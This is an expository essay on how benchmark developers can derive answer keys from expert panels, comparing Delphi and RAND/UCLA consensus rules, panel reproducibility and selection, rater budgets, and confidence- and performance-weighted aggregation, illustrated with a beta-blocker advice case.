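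Anonymity makes it easier to hold an unpopular view, or to drop one without embarrassment. But the feedback after the first round shows the experts each other's answers, so their errors are no longer independent. A panelist who moves toward the middle may have learned of a trial she had missed, or may just be tired of disagreeing with the group. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that extra rounds can produce "forced consensus", in which dissenters give in to get the process over with, and they recommend fixing the number of rounds in advance.

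The usual statistics don't show whether experts changed their ratings because they learned something or because they gave in to the group. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated a three-round Delphi 1,000 times. The experts' readiness to conform strongly affected seven of the nine measures of consensus. One of the two exceptions, the interquartile range, depended heavily on panel size instead. Anyone who builds an answer key from the final round should therefore also publish the first-round ratings, since those are the only ones the experts gave independently.

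Khodyakov and colleagues also advise against offering "I do not know" as an answer, because panelists can give a best guess and correct it later. That is reasonable for a forecast, but guesses and knowledge will look alike in the results unless the conveners also ask panelists how confident they are.

### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles adapted Delphi to find out how often doctors carried out procedures that patients didn't need, or withheld ones that they did. Randomized trials rarely cover the full variety of patients whom doctors see, and the researchers wanted experts to fill the gaps. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

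1. Researchers review the literature and send the review to every panelist.
2. Clinicians and researchers write a list of "indications", which are hypothetical patients defined by symptoms, history and test results. Lists have run from about 200 indications to more than 3,000.
3. The conveners recruit between 7 and 15 experts. Nine is traditional, but the number has no special justification beyond being large enough for variety and small enough for discussion.
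4. Each expert, working alone, rates the procedure for each indication from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).
5. The experts meet for a day or two under a moderator. Each has a sheet that shows the spread of the group's ratings and the expert's own. They discuss the disagreements and then rate everything again, individually.
6. The researchers classify each indication by its median rating. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the ratings show "disagreement", the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median.

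The shared literature review probably makes each expert more competent, but it also gives them all the same source of error, as the textbook did in the earlier invented example.

A procedure counts as appropriate if its benefits exceed its harms "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", leaving cost aside. Each rating therefore combines a forecast of the procedure's effects with a judgment about whether the benefits are worth the harms. An expert who doubts that a drug prevents strokes and an expert who thinks the tiredness it causes outweighs that benefit may both circle a 4. A 5 is ambiguous even by the method's own rules, because it can mean that benefits and harms are about equal or that the expert can't judge. If all nine panelists circle a 5, they could all think the benefits and harms are about equal, or they could all be unable to judge.

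The experts also rate for an average patient who sees an average physician in an average hospital. For the 68-year-old woman on a beta-blocker, severe tiredness would affect the rating only if the indication mentioned it. Fitch and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the criteria as a starting point for discussing a particular patient's risks and benefits. They note that patients may reasonably prefer something else.

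### How ratings become "consensus"

Suppose nine experts rate whether women like her should stay on the drug, and their second-round ratings are 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7.

| Rule | Applied to the nine ratings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus if at least 75% rate 7 or higher | 7 of 9, or 78% | Consensus |
| Consensus if at least 80% rate 7 or higher | 7 of 9, or 78% | No consensus |
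| RAND "classic" rule: disagreement if at least three ratings are 1–3 and at least three are 7–9 | Two low, seven high | No disagreement, so "appropriate" |
| RAND "relaxed" rule: drop the highest and lowest rating; disagreement if both 1–3 and 7–9 still occur | A 3 remains, with six high ratings | Disagreement, so "uncertain" |

On a panel of nine, the 75% rule requires seven experts to agree (78%), and the 80% rule requires eight (89%). If exactly seven choose "continue the drug", a developer would enter it as the correct answer under the 75% rule but leave the question out of the benchmark under the 80% rule.

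RAND's researchers tried several definitions of disagreement before they settled on the classic one. Other researchers have often been less careful. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Ninety-eight aimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, most often as percent agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Researchers reported consensus in 86 studies but had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of them. In the other 44, they could have chosen a rule after seeing the ratings. A decade later, *A Systematic Scoping Review of Essential Methodological Elements for Developing a Tool* (Medina, Mendieta and colleagues, 2024) still describes a lack of established standards.

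Whether a panel is found to have reached consensus can depend on the rule used to define it. Khodyakov and colleagues describe a test in which their team applied five common types of measure, such as a median alone or a mean with a measure of spread. Depending on the measure, the experts had reached consensus on almost all the questions or on none.

Some definitions of consensus hardly measure agreement. In *Designing a Standardized Laparoscopy Curriculum for Gynecology Residents*, Shore, Lefebvre and colleagues (2015) asked 39 experts to rate possible curriculum components and defined consensus as a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80. Alpha calculated across raters estimates the reliability of the panel's average rating, so it rises with the number of raters, as in the Spearman–Brown formula. If the team calculated it this way, 39 experts would reach 0.80 even if each pair's ratings correlated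 at only about 0.09.

### Whether a second panel gives the same answer

The direct way to test whether an answer key is stable is to convene another panel. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, did this for hysterectomy and for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart through bypass surgery or angioplasty. For each procedure, they drew three panels of nine from a list of experts nominated by specialty societies, using stratified random sampling so that each panel had a similar mix of specialties. The three panels rated the same scenarios without contact with one another.

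| | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization inappropriate or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization necessary or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same kappa although their raw agreement differs by about 20 points. This is probably because few of the heart scenarios were inappropriate, which lowers kappa. The panels were most consistent about which heart patients needed the procedure, a question on which they had strong trial evidence. Fitch and colleagues suggest that the method is most reliable when panels can extrapolate from such evidence, and they judge its reliability for hysterectomy less than adequate.

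Shekelle's team then applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients. The share of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so the strictest panel would have rejected about twice as many as the most lenient. For necessary operations, the variation was 20%. The team concluded that the criteria may help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves direct the care of an individual. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, including Shekelle, reviewed the methodological studies in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (2012) and reached a more favorable conclusion. The two conclusions are compatible because errors on single scenarios can partly cancel out in an overall rate, though not in a chatbot's advice to one woman.

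The three panels came from one list and had the same mix of specialties, so the experiment shows only how much chance in selecting the members affects the ratings. Changing the mix of specialties shifts the ratings predictably. Fitch and colleagues report that, on mixed panels, the doctors who perform a procedure give it the highest average ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Panels drawn from a single discipline also rate more indications as appropriate than mixed panels do.

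Surgeons may favor surgery out of self-interest or because they know more about what it achieves, and the ratings can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a panel's composition can determine its verdict. One American panel on bypass surgery and angioplasty had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform invasive procedures, one cardiologist who does not, and two internists. The six members from the invasive specialties could set the median by themselves. The other three could prevent a verdict of "appropriate" only if all of them rated the procedure 3 or lower. In the Netherlands, a panel on prostate treatment consisted entirely of urologists, because urologists choose the treatment there.

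### More raters or more questions

Most developers have a fixed budget, so they can get more raters per question only by asking fewer questions. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) of Google Research report that the usual one to five raters per question is often too few, and that more than ten are often necessary.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation fitted to real sets of human ratings. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and Model B draws from a distorted version of it, so A is better by construction. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to find the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test would detect the difference (*p* ≤ 0.05).

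The best split depended mostly on how they scored the models. One score, accuracy, asks whether the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Another, total variation, compares the full spread. If 60% of raters call a reply safe and 40% call it unsafe, a model that answers "safe" 90% of the time has the right majority, but its spread is off by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With a moderate distortion of model B, these were the smallest sufficient budgets:

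| Ratings of | Matching the majority | Matching the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

So the advice to use more than ten raters applies to developers who care about the range of opinion. For matching a majority, having more items with one or two raters each worked better in the simulation. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest *p*-value, that number dropped to ten or fewer for the full-spread score.

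Earlier studies differed on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, although its data had only three ratings per item. Raters also carry their habits from one item to the next, which simpler simulations ignore. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for toxicity, using a different score.

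These results are seriously limited for welfare judgments because five hundred ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. Six conversations may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but they can't cover health, money, relationships and distress, so the benchmark would lack content validity. Pandita and colleagues also say they have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data. Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove a bias they share.

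The results suggest treating the parts of a piece of advice differently. How much experts disagree matters little when they are judging whether stopping a drug raises the risk of a stroke, and the money is better spent on more cases and on follow-up. But when a panel is asked how much tiredness is worth accepting, it contributes mostly by showing how much opinions vary, and nine people are too few to measure that.

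### Voting and discussion until agreement

When experts disagree, conveners can count votes or have the experts talk until they agree. Delphi and the RAND/UCLA method count votes, and the RAND/UCLA moderator tells panelists that they don't have to agree. The panel's discussion is meant to separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or by panelists picturing different patients. The consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health instead continued until the participants had accepted a written statement.

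*Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018), an early study of medical AI, made a strong case for having experts discuss their disagreements. Retinal specialists separately graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a grade. A majority vote of ophthalmologists identified only 83.8% of the cases that the specialists had agreed were moderate or worse, though it rarely produced a false alarm (specificity 98.1%). Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, were the most common reason the majority vote differed from the agreed grade, accounting for 36% of the discrepancies. Image artifacts accounted for another 20%.

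The 83.8% figure overstates the benefit of discussion, because the specialists had more training than the ophthalmologists and also followed a different procedure. No independent test confirmed the agreed grades. The kinds of error graders make are better evidence that discussion helps. If two graders overlook a small red dot, the third can point it out and the others will see it, whereas a majority vote would discard the third grader's correct answer.

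Some disagreements about welfare persist even when experts share the same facts, because they weigh the outcomes differently. A cardiologist who has forgotten that other drugs exist for high blood pressure will concede the point as soon as a colleague mentions them, but nobody can point to a correct answer on how much tiredness is worth accepting to prevent a stroke. Pressing experts to agree in such cases mainly hides their differences, and the most persistent or senior member may decide which weighting the panel adopts. Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely control this influence. They suggest, among other things, that the moderator avoid eye contact with aggressive participants and seek out quiet ones during coffee breaks.

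Discussion can also push a panel in one direction. Fitch and colleagues describe a Spanish panel on heart procedures that met again to resolve 90 apparent inconsistencies among some 2,000 indications, such as a procedure rated appropriate for a patient with a normal stress test but not for an otherwise identical patient with an abnormal one. The experts agreed unanimously on the changes, and almost all of them raised the appropriateness rating. The experts could have removed the inconsistencies by lowering the higher rating instead. They may have had good clinical reasons for raising the lower one, but their unanimity doesn't show that they did.

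### Who ends up on the panel

Selection starts with a definition of expertise. Fitch and colleagues recommend acknowledged leaders in a specialty who have no conflicts of interest and who come from different regions and kinds of practice. They also advise conveners to avoid people who are domineering or have rigid views on the subject. This improves the meeting but excludes some of the people most likely to dissent. Patients are usually absent from clinical panels, as Khodyakov and colleagues note, although some Delphi conveners now count lived experience as expertise. A panel on beta-blockers, for example, would be quite different if it included people who had stopped taking them because of fatigue.

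Sometimes the definition of an expert nearly guarantees the panel's answer. Vaughan-Graham and Cott (2016), in *Defining a Bobath clinical framework*, sought consensus on the principles of the Bobath concept, an approach to rehabilitation for people with neurological damage, such as from a stroke. Their experts were the 204 full members of the international association of Bobath instructors. These instructors are the right people to ask what Bobath practice consists of, but they would be a poor choice for judging whether it is good for patients, because they teach it.

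The people who invite experts to a panel usually also write its questions. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues published *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use on adolescent mental health*. The team included Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* argues that phones have badly harmed teenagers. More than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines assessed 26 claims in a Delphi process. Between 92% and 97% of respondents rated the main conclusions accurate or somewhat accurate, including that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use of phones and social media correlates with attention problems and behavioral addiction.

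Critics objected that the panel and the list of claims leaned toward harm, and that agreement among researchers is no substitute for causal evidence. The authors replied that they had sought researchers with a broad range of views, and that the statement describes the evidence for age limits and school phone bans as preliminary. This reply is partly convincing, because a one-sided panel would be unlikely to insist on that caveat. But the title limits the exercise to negative effects, so even a balanced panel could not have weighed them against the benefits. The wording also helps explain the high percentages, because a researcher who blames phones for the decline and one who thinks unhappy teenagers simply use phones more can both accept that the two "correlate". Agreement of 92% to 97% does not support a chatbot telling a parent to take away a phone, which would require a much stronger claim.

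Even a survey sent to a broad group records only the views of those who reply. Peter Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, tried to avoid handpicked panels. Coordinators emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, asking them to respond to the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The survey took about ten seconds, and 6,807 people (34%) answered. That is a good response rate for an unsolicited email, and there is little reason to think that the other two-thirds doubt the statement. On a contested question, the same response rate would leave much more uncertainty about the views of those who didn't reply. If 90% of respondents agreed with a statement, agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 31% to 97%. The method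 also samples scientists in general, most of whom know no more about a specialized topic such as beta-blockers than other educated people do.

Delphi panels then lose members between rounds. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, losing half or more is not rare. Of the 204 Bobath instructors, 94 answered the first round, 68 the second and 66 the third. All 12 remaining statements reached consensus in the third round. The threshold was 80% of respondents, so agreement from 53 people, about a quarter of the 204 instructors, was enough for consensus on a statement.

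Dropout can create consensus without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 13 of 20 experts (65%) favor a statement, short of a 75% threshold for consensus. If four of the seven opponents find the exercise pointless and leave, support rises to 13 of 16, or 81%. Readers who see only the final percentage can't tell whether this happened, whether four people left for reasons unrelated to their views, or whether discussion changed minds. Conveners can guard against this misreading by publishing the first-round answers of those who left.

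Money affects who takes part in a panel and how much others trust the result. Khodyakov and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which only 8% of Delphi studies described any incentive. People are more likely to join unpaid panels if they care strongly about the subject or their employers cover their time. Conveners may offer co-authorship instead, which gives panelists a reason to finish and perhaps to avoid dissenting. People who recruit clinicians to grade chatbots face the same choices.

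The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines, has faced disputes about both money and appointments. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. Medical societies replied that members already had to disclose their interests and abstain where they had a conflict, and that the dismissals lost expertise and undermined trust. Kennedy then chose the replacements, several of whom had publicly criticized vaccines or vaccination policy. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, declined to attend the new committee's first meeting and continued to publish its own vaccine schedule.

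The two bodies soon disagreed. In September 2025 the committee voted to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision for everyone aged six months and over, while the Academy had recommended it for all children aged 6 to 23 months because of their high risk of severe illness. In December 2025 the committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. If the mother had tested negative, the parents were to decide with a doctor, and babies who did not get the birth dose were to wait until they were at least two months old. Members who supported the change argued that these babies face a very low risk, that several other wealthy countries do not vaccinate all newborns, and that the safety evidence was too thin. The Academy still recommended a dose within 24 hours of birth for all babies, arguing that screening misses some infected mothers, that babies can also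 catch the virus from other people, and that the vaccine has a long safety record.

The Academy has the stronger case on the medical facts, since about nine in ten babies infected at birth develop a chronic infection, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. Whether a small risk justifies a universal recommendation, and how much to leave to parents, are partly questions of values, and the 8–3 vote combined them with the medical questions. A developer who used the committee's recommendations as an answer key would have marked "vaccinate at birth" correct for these babies in November 2025 and incorrect a month later, while an answer key based on the Academy's recommendations would have stayed the same.

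## Weighting experts by confidence or track record

On a RAND/UCLA panel, a cardiologist who has studied beta-blockers for twenty years has the same vote as an internist who rarely prescribes them. Giving more weight to the experts who know more should make the panel more accurate, provided the conveners can identify them. The conveners can ask the experts how sure they are, test them on questions with known answers, or ask them to predict how their colleagues will vote.

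### Votes and confidence on the Clark Center panel

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school has polled a panel of leading US economists since 2011. Older studies call it the IGM panel, after the center's former name. Members receive a poll by email about twice a month, according to Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions*. They respond to a statement on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or say "no opinion". They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

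The center then publishes two charts, which Clark Center Forum's *Methodology* explains. The raw chart shows each answer as a share of the whole panel, including members who did not reply. The weighted chart leaves those members out and counts each answer in proportion to the economist's confidence:

weighted share of an answer = total confidence of those who gave it / total confidence of everyone who replied

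In an invented example, the center asks ten economists whether most households with a mortgage would do better to pay it down than to invest their spare money. Five agree, with confidence levels of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Three disagree, with levels of 8, 8 and 9. One is uncertain, at level 5, and one does not reply.

| | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole panel | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
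| Share of those who replied | 56% | 33% | 11% | – |
| Weighted by confidence | 40% | 50% | 10% | – |

Economists favor paying down the mortgage in the raw chart but investing in the weighted one. A developer's choice of chart for the answer key would therefore determine whether a chatbot's advice was marked correct or wrong. The weighted result is better only if the three dissenters had good reason to be more confident than their colleagues.

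The confidence level can also mean different things. In 2026 the center asked whether AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers over the next ten years. Clark Center Forum's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) lists Daron Acemoglu as uncertain because he found little evidence outside coding. On Clark Center Forum's page for the poll, Iván Werning calls his answer a "guesstimate" and says he gave it low confidence because so much is unknown. Both men doubted that the evidence settles the question, but Acemoglu recorded his doubt in his vote and Werning in his confidence level. Weighting by confidence discounts a hesitant guess like Werning's but counts an "uncertain" vote almost in full if the expert is sure that nobody knows.

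In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analyzed the panel's answers to 80 questions. Only 6% of the answers opposed the side that most of the panel took, and on 32 questions nobody opposed it. Their definition of consensus is generous because it doesn't count "uncertain" as dissent. For example, they counted it as consensus when 54% thought the Federal Reserve's new policies would not raise growth by at least 1% and 41% were uncertain. When they counted any departure from the most common answer as dissent, the share of dissenting answers rose from 6% to 30%.

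The amount of earlier research on a question was the best predictor of agreement. On questions with a large literature, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share opposing the consensus was 8 points lower. Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves. They found no sign of liberal and conservative camps, and economists from the same university or PhD program were no more likely to agree with each other. These results fit the view that economists follow the evidence, though a shared literature can also lead them to the same errors.

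Gordon and Dahl also examined what predicts confidence, which averaged 6.1. Other things equal, confidence was 1.1 points higher on questions with a large literature and 0.7 higher among economists working in the relevant field. It was also 0.3 points higher among men than women, 0.5 higher among people who had worked in Washington, and 1.5 higher among economists with a PhD from Chicago than among those with one from Berkeley. Confidence therefore partly reflects knowledge, but where an economist trained seems to matter about twice as much as whether they work in the relevant field. The Chicago estimate is rough (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.5), and all the factors together explain only 11% of the variation. Weighting by confidence would give Chicago graduates more influence, but since graduates of the same program did not tend to vote alike, this would probably add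 noise rather than bias the results in one direction.

Weighting votes by confidence amplifies strong opinions. A 2016 analysis of the panel's votes, published on the personal blog pstblog, found that economists were more confident when they agreed or disagreed strongly. Confidence also rose with distance from the panel's median view, but 25 of the 7,024 votes accounted for most of that pattern.

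### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Most of the panel's statements have no agreed answer, so its data can't show whether the more confident economists are right more often. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, used questions that do have answers. Students at the University of Haifa, each working alone, chose between two options and said how confident they were. Koriat then paired students of similar accuracy and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. Before comparing their confidence, he adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident students would not dominate their pairs.

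One task was to spot which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item. In another, students judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and Koriat deliberately included pairs that mislead most people. A third task used general-knowledge questions, many of them also deceptive. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
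|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item | 67.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Lines and shapes, most students right | 82.5 | 85.9 | 79.2 |
| Lines and shapes, most students wrong | 26.6 | 19.9 | 31.9 |
| General knowledge, most students right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge, most students wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

Taking the more confident answer beat the better member of the pair when most students were right, and did worse when most were wrong. The loss in the last row could be due to chance. But on those questions, students who chose the wrong answer were more confident on average (70.6%) than those who chose the right one (65.9%), a statistically significant difference.

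Koriat's explanation is that people answer by sampling whatever clues come to mind, and feel confident when most of those clues support the same answer. Because people share most of their clues, they are more confident when they give the common answer. Someone deciding whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra will think of many facts that suggest Sydney. A person who answers Canberra has to set those facts aside and may well feel less sure.

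Weighting by confidence tends to increase the majority's share, whether or not the majority is right. On the general-knowledge questions that most students got right, about 81% of the answers were correct. Weighting the answers by the average confidence levels Koriat reports would raise that share to about 83%. On the questions that most students got wrong, it would lower the correct share from 23% to about 22%. These shifts are small, but the second would make a wrong answer key look slightly better supported.

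The participants were students who answered trivia and judged shapes, and experts may know the limits of their knowledge better than students do. The mechanism could still affect cardiologists, who rely on the same trials and guidelines. If a guideline is mistaken, the doctor who doubts it may report less confidence than the colleagues who repeat it.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's "classical model" replaces self-reported confidence with a test. Experts estimate the quantities the conveners want to know, and also answer test questions from their field whose answers the conveners know or will soon learn. For the 68-year-old woman on a beta-blocker, a test question might ask how many of 1,000 older patients in a hospital registry were hospitalized with heart failure within six months of stopping the drug. The expert typically gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5%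 chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

The calibration score, which Cooke now calls "statistical accuracy", compares these probabilities with what happened. If they are right, about 5% of true values should fall below the expert's lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. With *N* test questions, expected shares *p*ᵢ and observed shares *s*ᵢ, the mismatch is

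2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), summed over the four intervals

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means the expert's probabilities are almost certainly wrong.

An expert who gives extremely wide ranges can be well calibrated and still useless. The information score therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability in a narrow part of the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

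Here are two invented experts who answered ten test questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99% | 1% |

Expert B gave much narrower ranges, which should have contained nine of the ten true values but contained only four. Such overconfidence appears to be common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate.

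Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weights on those 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study when the same questions were used to set and judge the weights, but that comparison favors performance weights. The fairest test would use the quantities that the panels were convened to estimate, but researchers can rarely observe those. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

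The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands within one panel. How much it matters depends on the use, since a woman deciding whether to stop a drug may be worse off with an overly precise forecast than with a vague one. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues measured accuracy more simply and found that the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons, though all of these reused data from 62 studies.

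Other tests gave weaker results. Clemen left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and found that performance weights came out ahead in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this procedure favors experts who did badly on the omitted question. In Cooke's example, one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the panel's probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel's probability of tails on the omitted toss drops to 32%. The objection is sound. Leaving out 20% of the questions at a time should reduce the problem but does not remove it.

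The main criticism is about what the test measures. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objects that they ignored the public data on experts' performance. In those data, the weights usually help on further questions of the same kind, but that doesn't establish that the test questions resemble the ones that matter, so that part of the criticism stands. Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method also takes considerable work.

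Unlike agreement statistics, test questions can reveal a bias that all the experts share. But reweighting the experts can't remove that bias, because the weights add up to one, so any weighted average still contains all of it.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that can overturn a majority without any test questions. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

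Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Assume people know these percentages but not which case is real. They start out thinking the two cases equally likely, then treat their own hunch as evidence.

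- Someone whose hunch is yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. This person predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes votes.
- Someone whose hunch is no puts the chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% yes votes.

Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% vote yes and 40% vote no. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73% yes votes. "Yes" wins the vote but falls 13 points short of the prediction, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular. In practice, people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to vote yes, while those who vote yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

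Weighting votes by confidence can't reliably identify the right answer, even with ideal respondents. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and the rest vote no with 83% confidence. The right answer to one is yes and to the other is no. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong.

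They tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, trivia, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and artworks that gallery professionals and students priced. The method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. Confidence weighting therefore made about 15% fewer errors than a majority vote, so it can help on a mixed set of questions despite Koriat's findings.

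The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia, where people mostly predicted close to even splits. The capitals test also suited it unusually well, because every item named the state's most populous city. The art results show more clearly why a majority can fail. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

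Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the best answer on the available evidence can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. If every panel member trusts the same mistaken textbook, there is no informed minority to find. People can also manipulate the result by understating how much support they expect for the answer they favor, although the researchers describe a payment scheme that rewards honest predictions.

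### Forecasts, trade-offs and views of a good life

All three methods suit the forecast about the woman's stroke risk. Conveners could take test questions from hospital records or from trials that have not yet reported, and calculate each cardiologist's weight from the answers. They would need new questions for other subjects, because skill at predicting strokes is weak evidence of skill at predicting loan defaults. Where no test is possible, they could ask each doctor to predict the others' answers. Confidence ratings are the easiest to collect but the least reliable when the whole field may be wrong.

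Some researchers already select people by track record when they ask about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 that included 38 highly accurate forecasters alongside 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts and 401 members of the public. A developer could recruit people to grade an AI system's forecasts in the same way. Weighting graders by their performance on test questions would be better than weighting them by their agreement with each other, which brought no improvement on Kohli's main dataset.

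These methods help much less with the trade-off between tiredness and strokes. A cardiologist who is 9 out of 10 confident that the protection is worth the tiredness may just hold her values firmly, and weighting by confidence would give the most opinionated doctors the most influence. The surprisingly popular method has a similar problem. Suppose 30% of cardiologists would take a severely tired patient off the drug, and their colleagues predict 15%. On a factual question, the surplus would suggest that the minority knows something the majority doesn't, but here it may mean only that doctors with this view seldom voice it.

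Conveners could test doctors on trade-offs by asking what share of the older people interviewed in the 2011 study would take a drug whose side effects interfered with daily life. The answer was 3%, and a doctor who guessed 40% would have shown a poor grasp of what patients want. But this still tests a forecast of other people's choices. A doctor could predict those choices perfectly but give the woman bad advice if she is one of the 3%.

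An expert's view of what makes the woman's life go well can't be tested against a known answer. A hedonist and an objective list theorist would disagree about which answers are correct, and a good record on heart failure doesn't qualify a cardiologist to choose between the two theories. The woman's own account of what she misses is better evidence than any weighted vote of experts.

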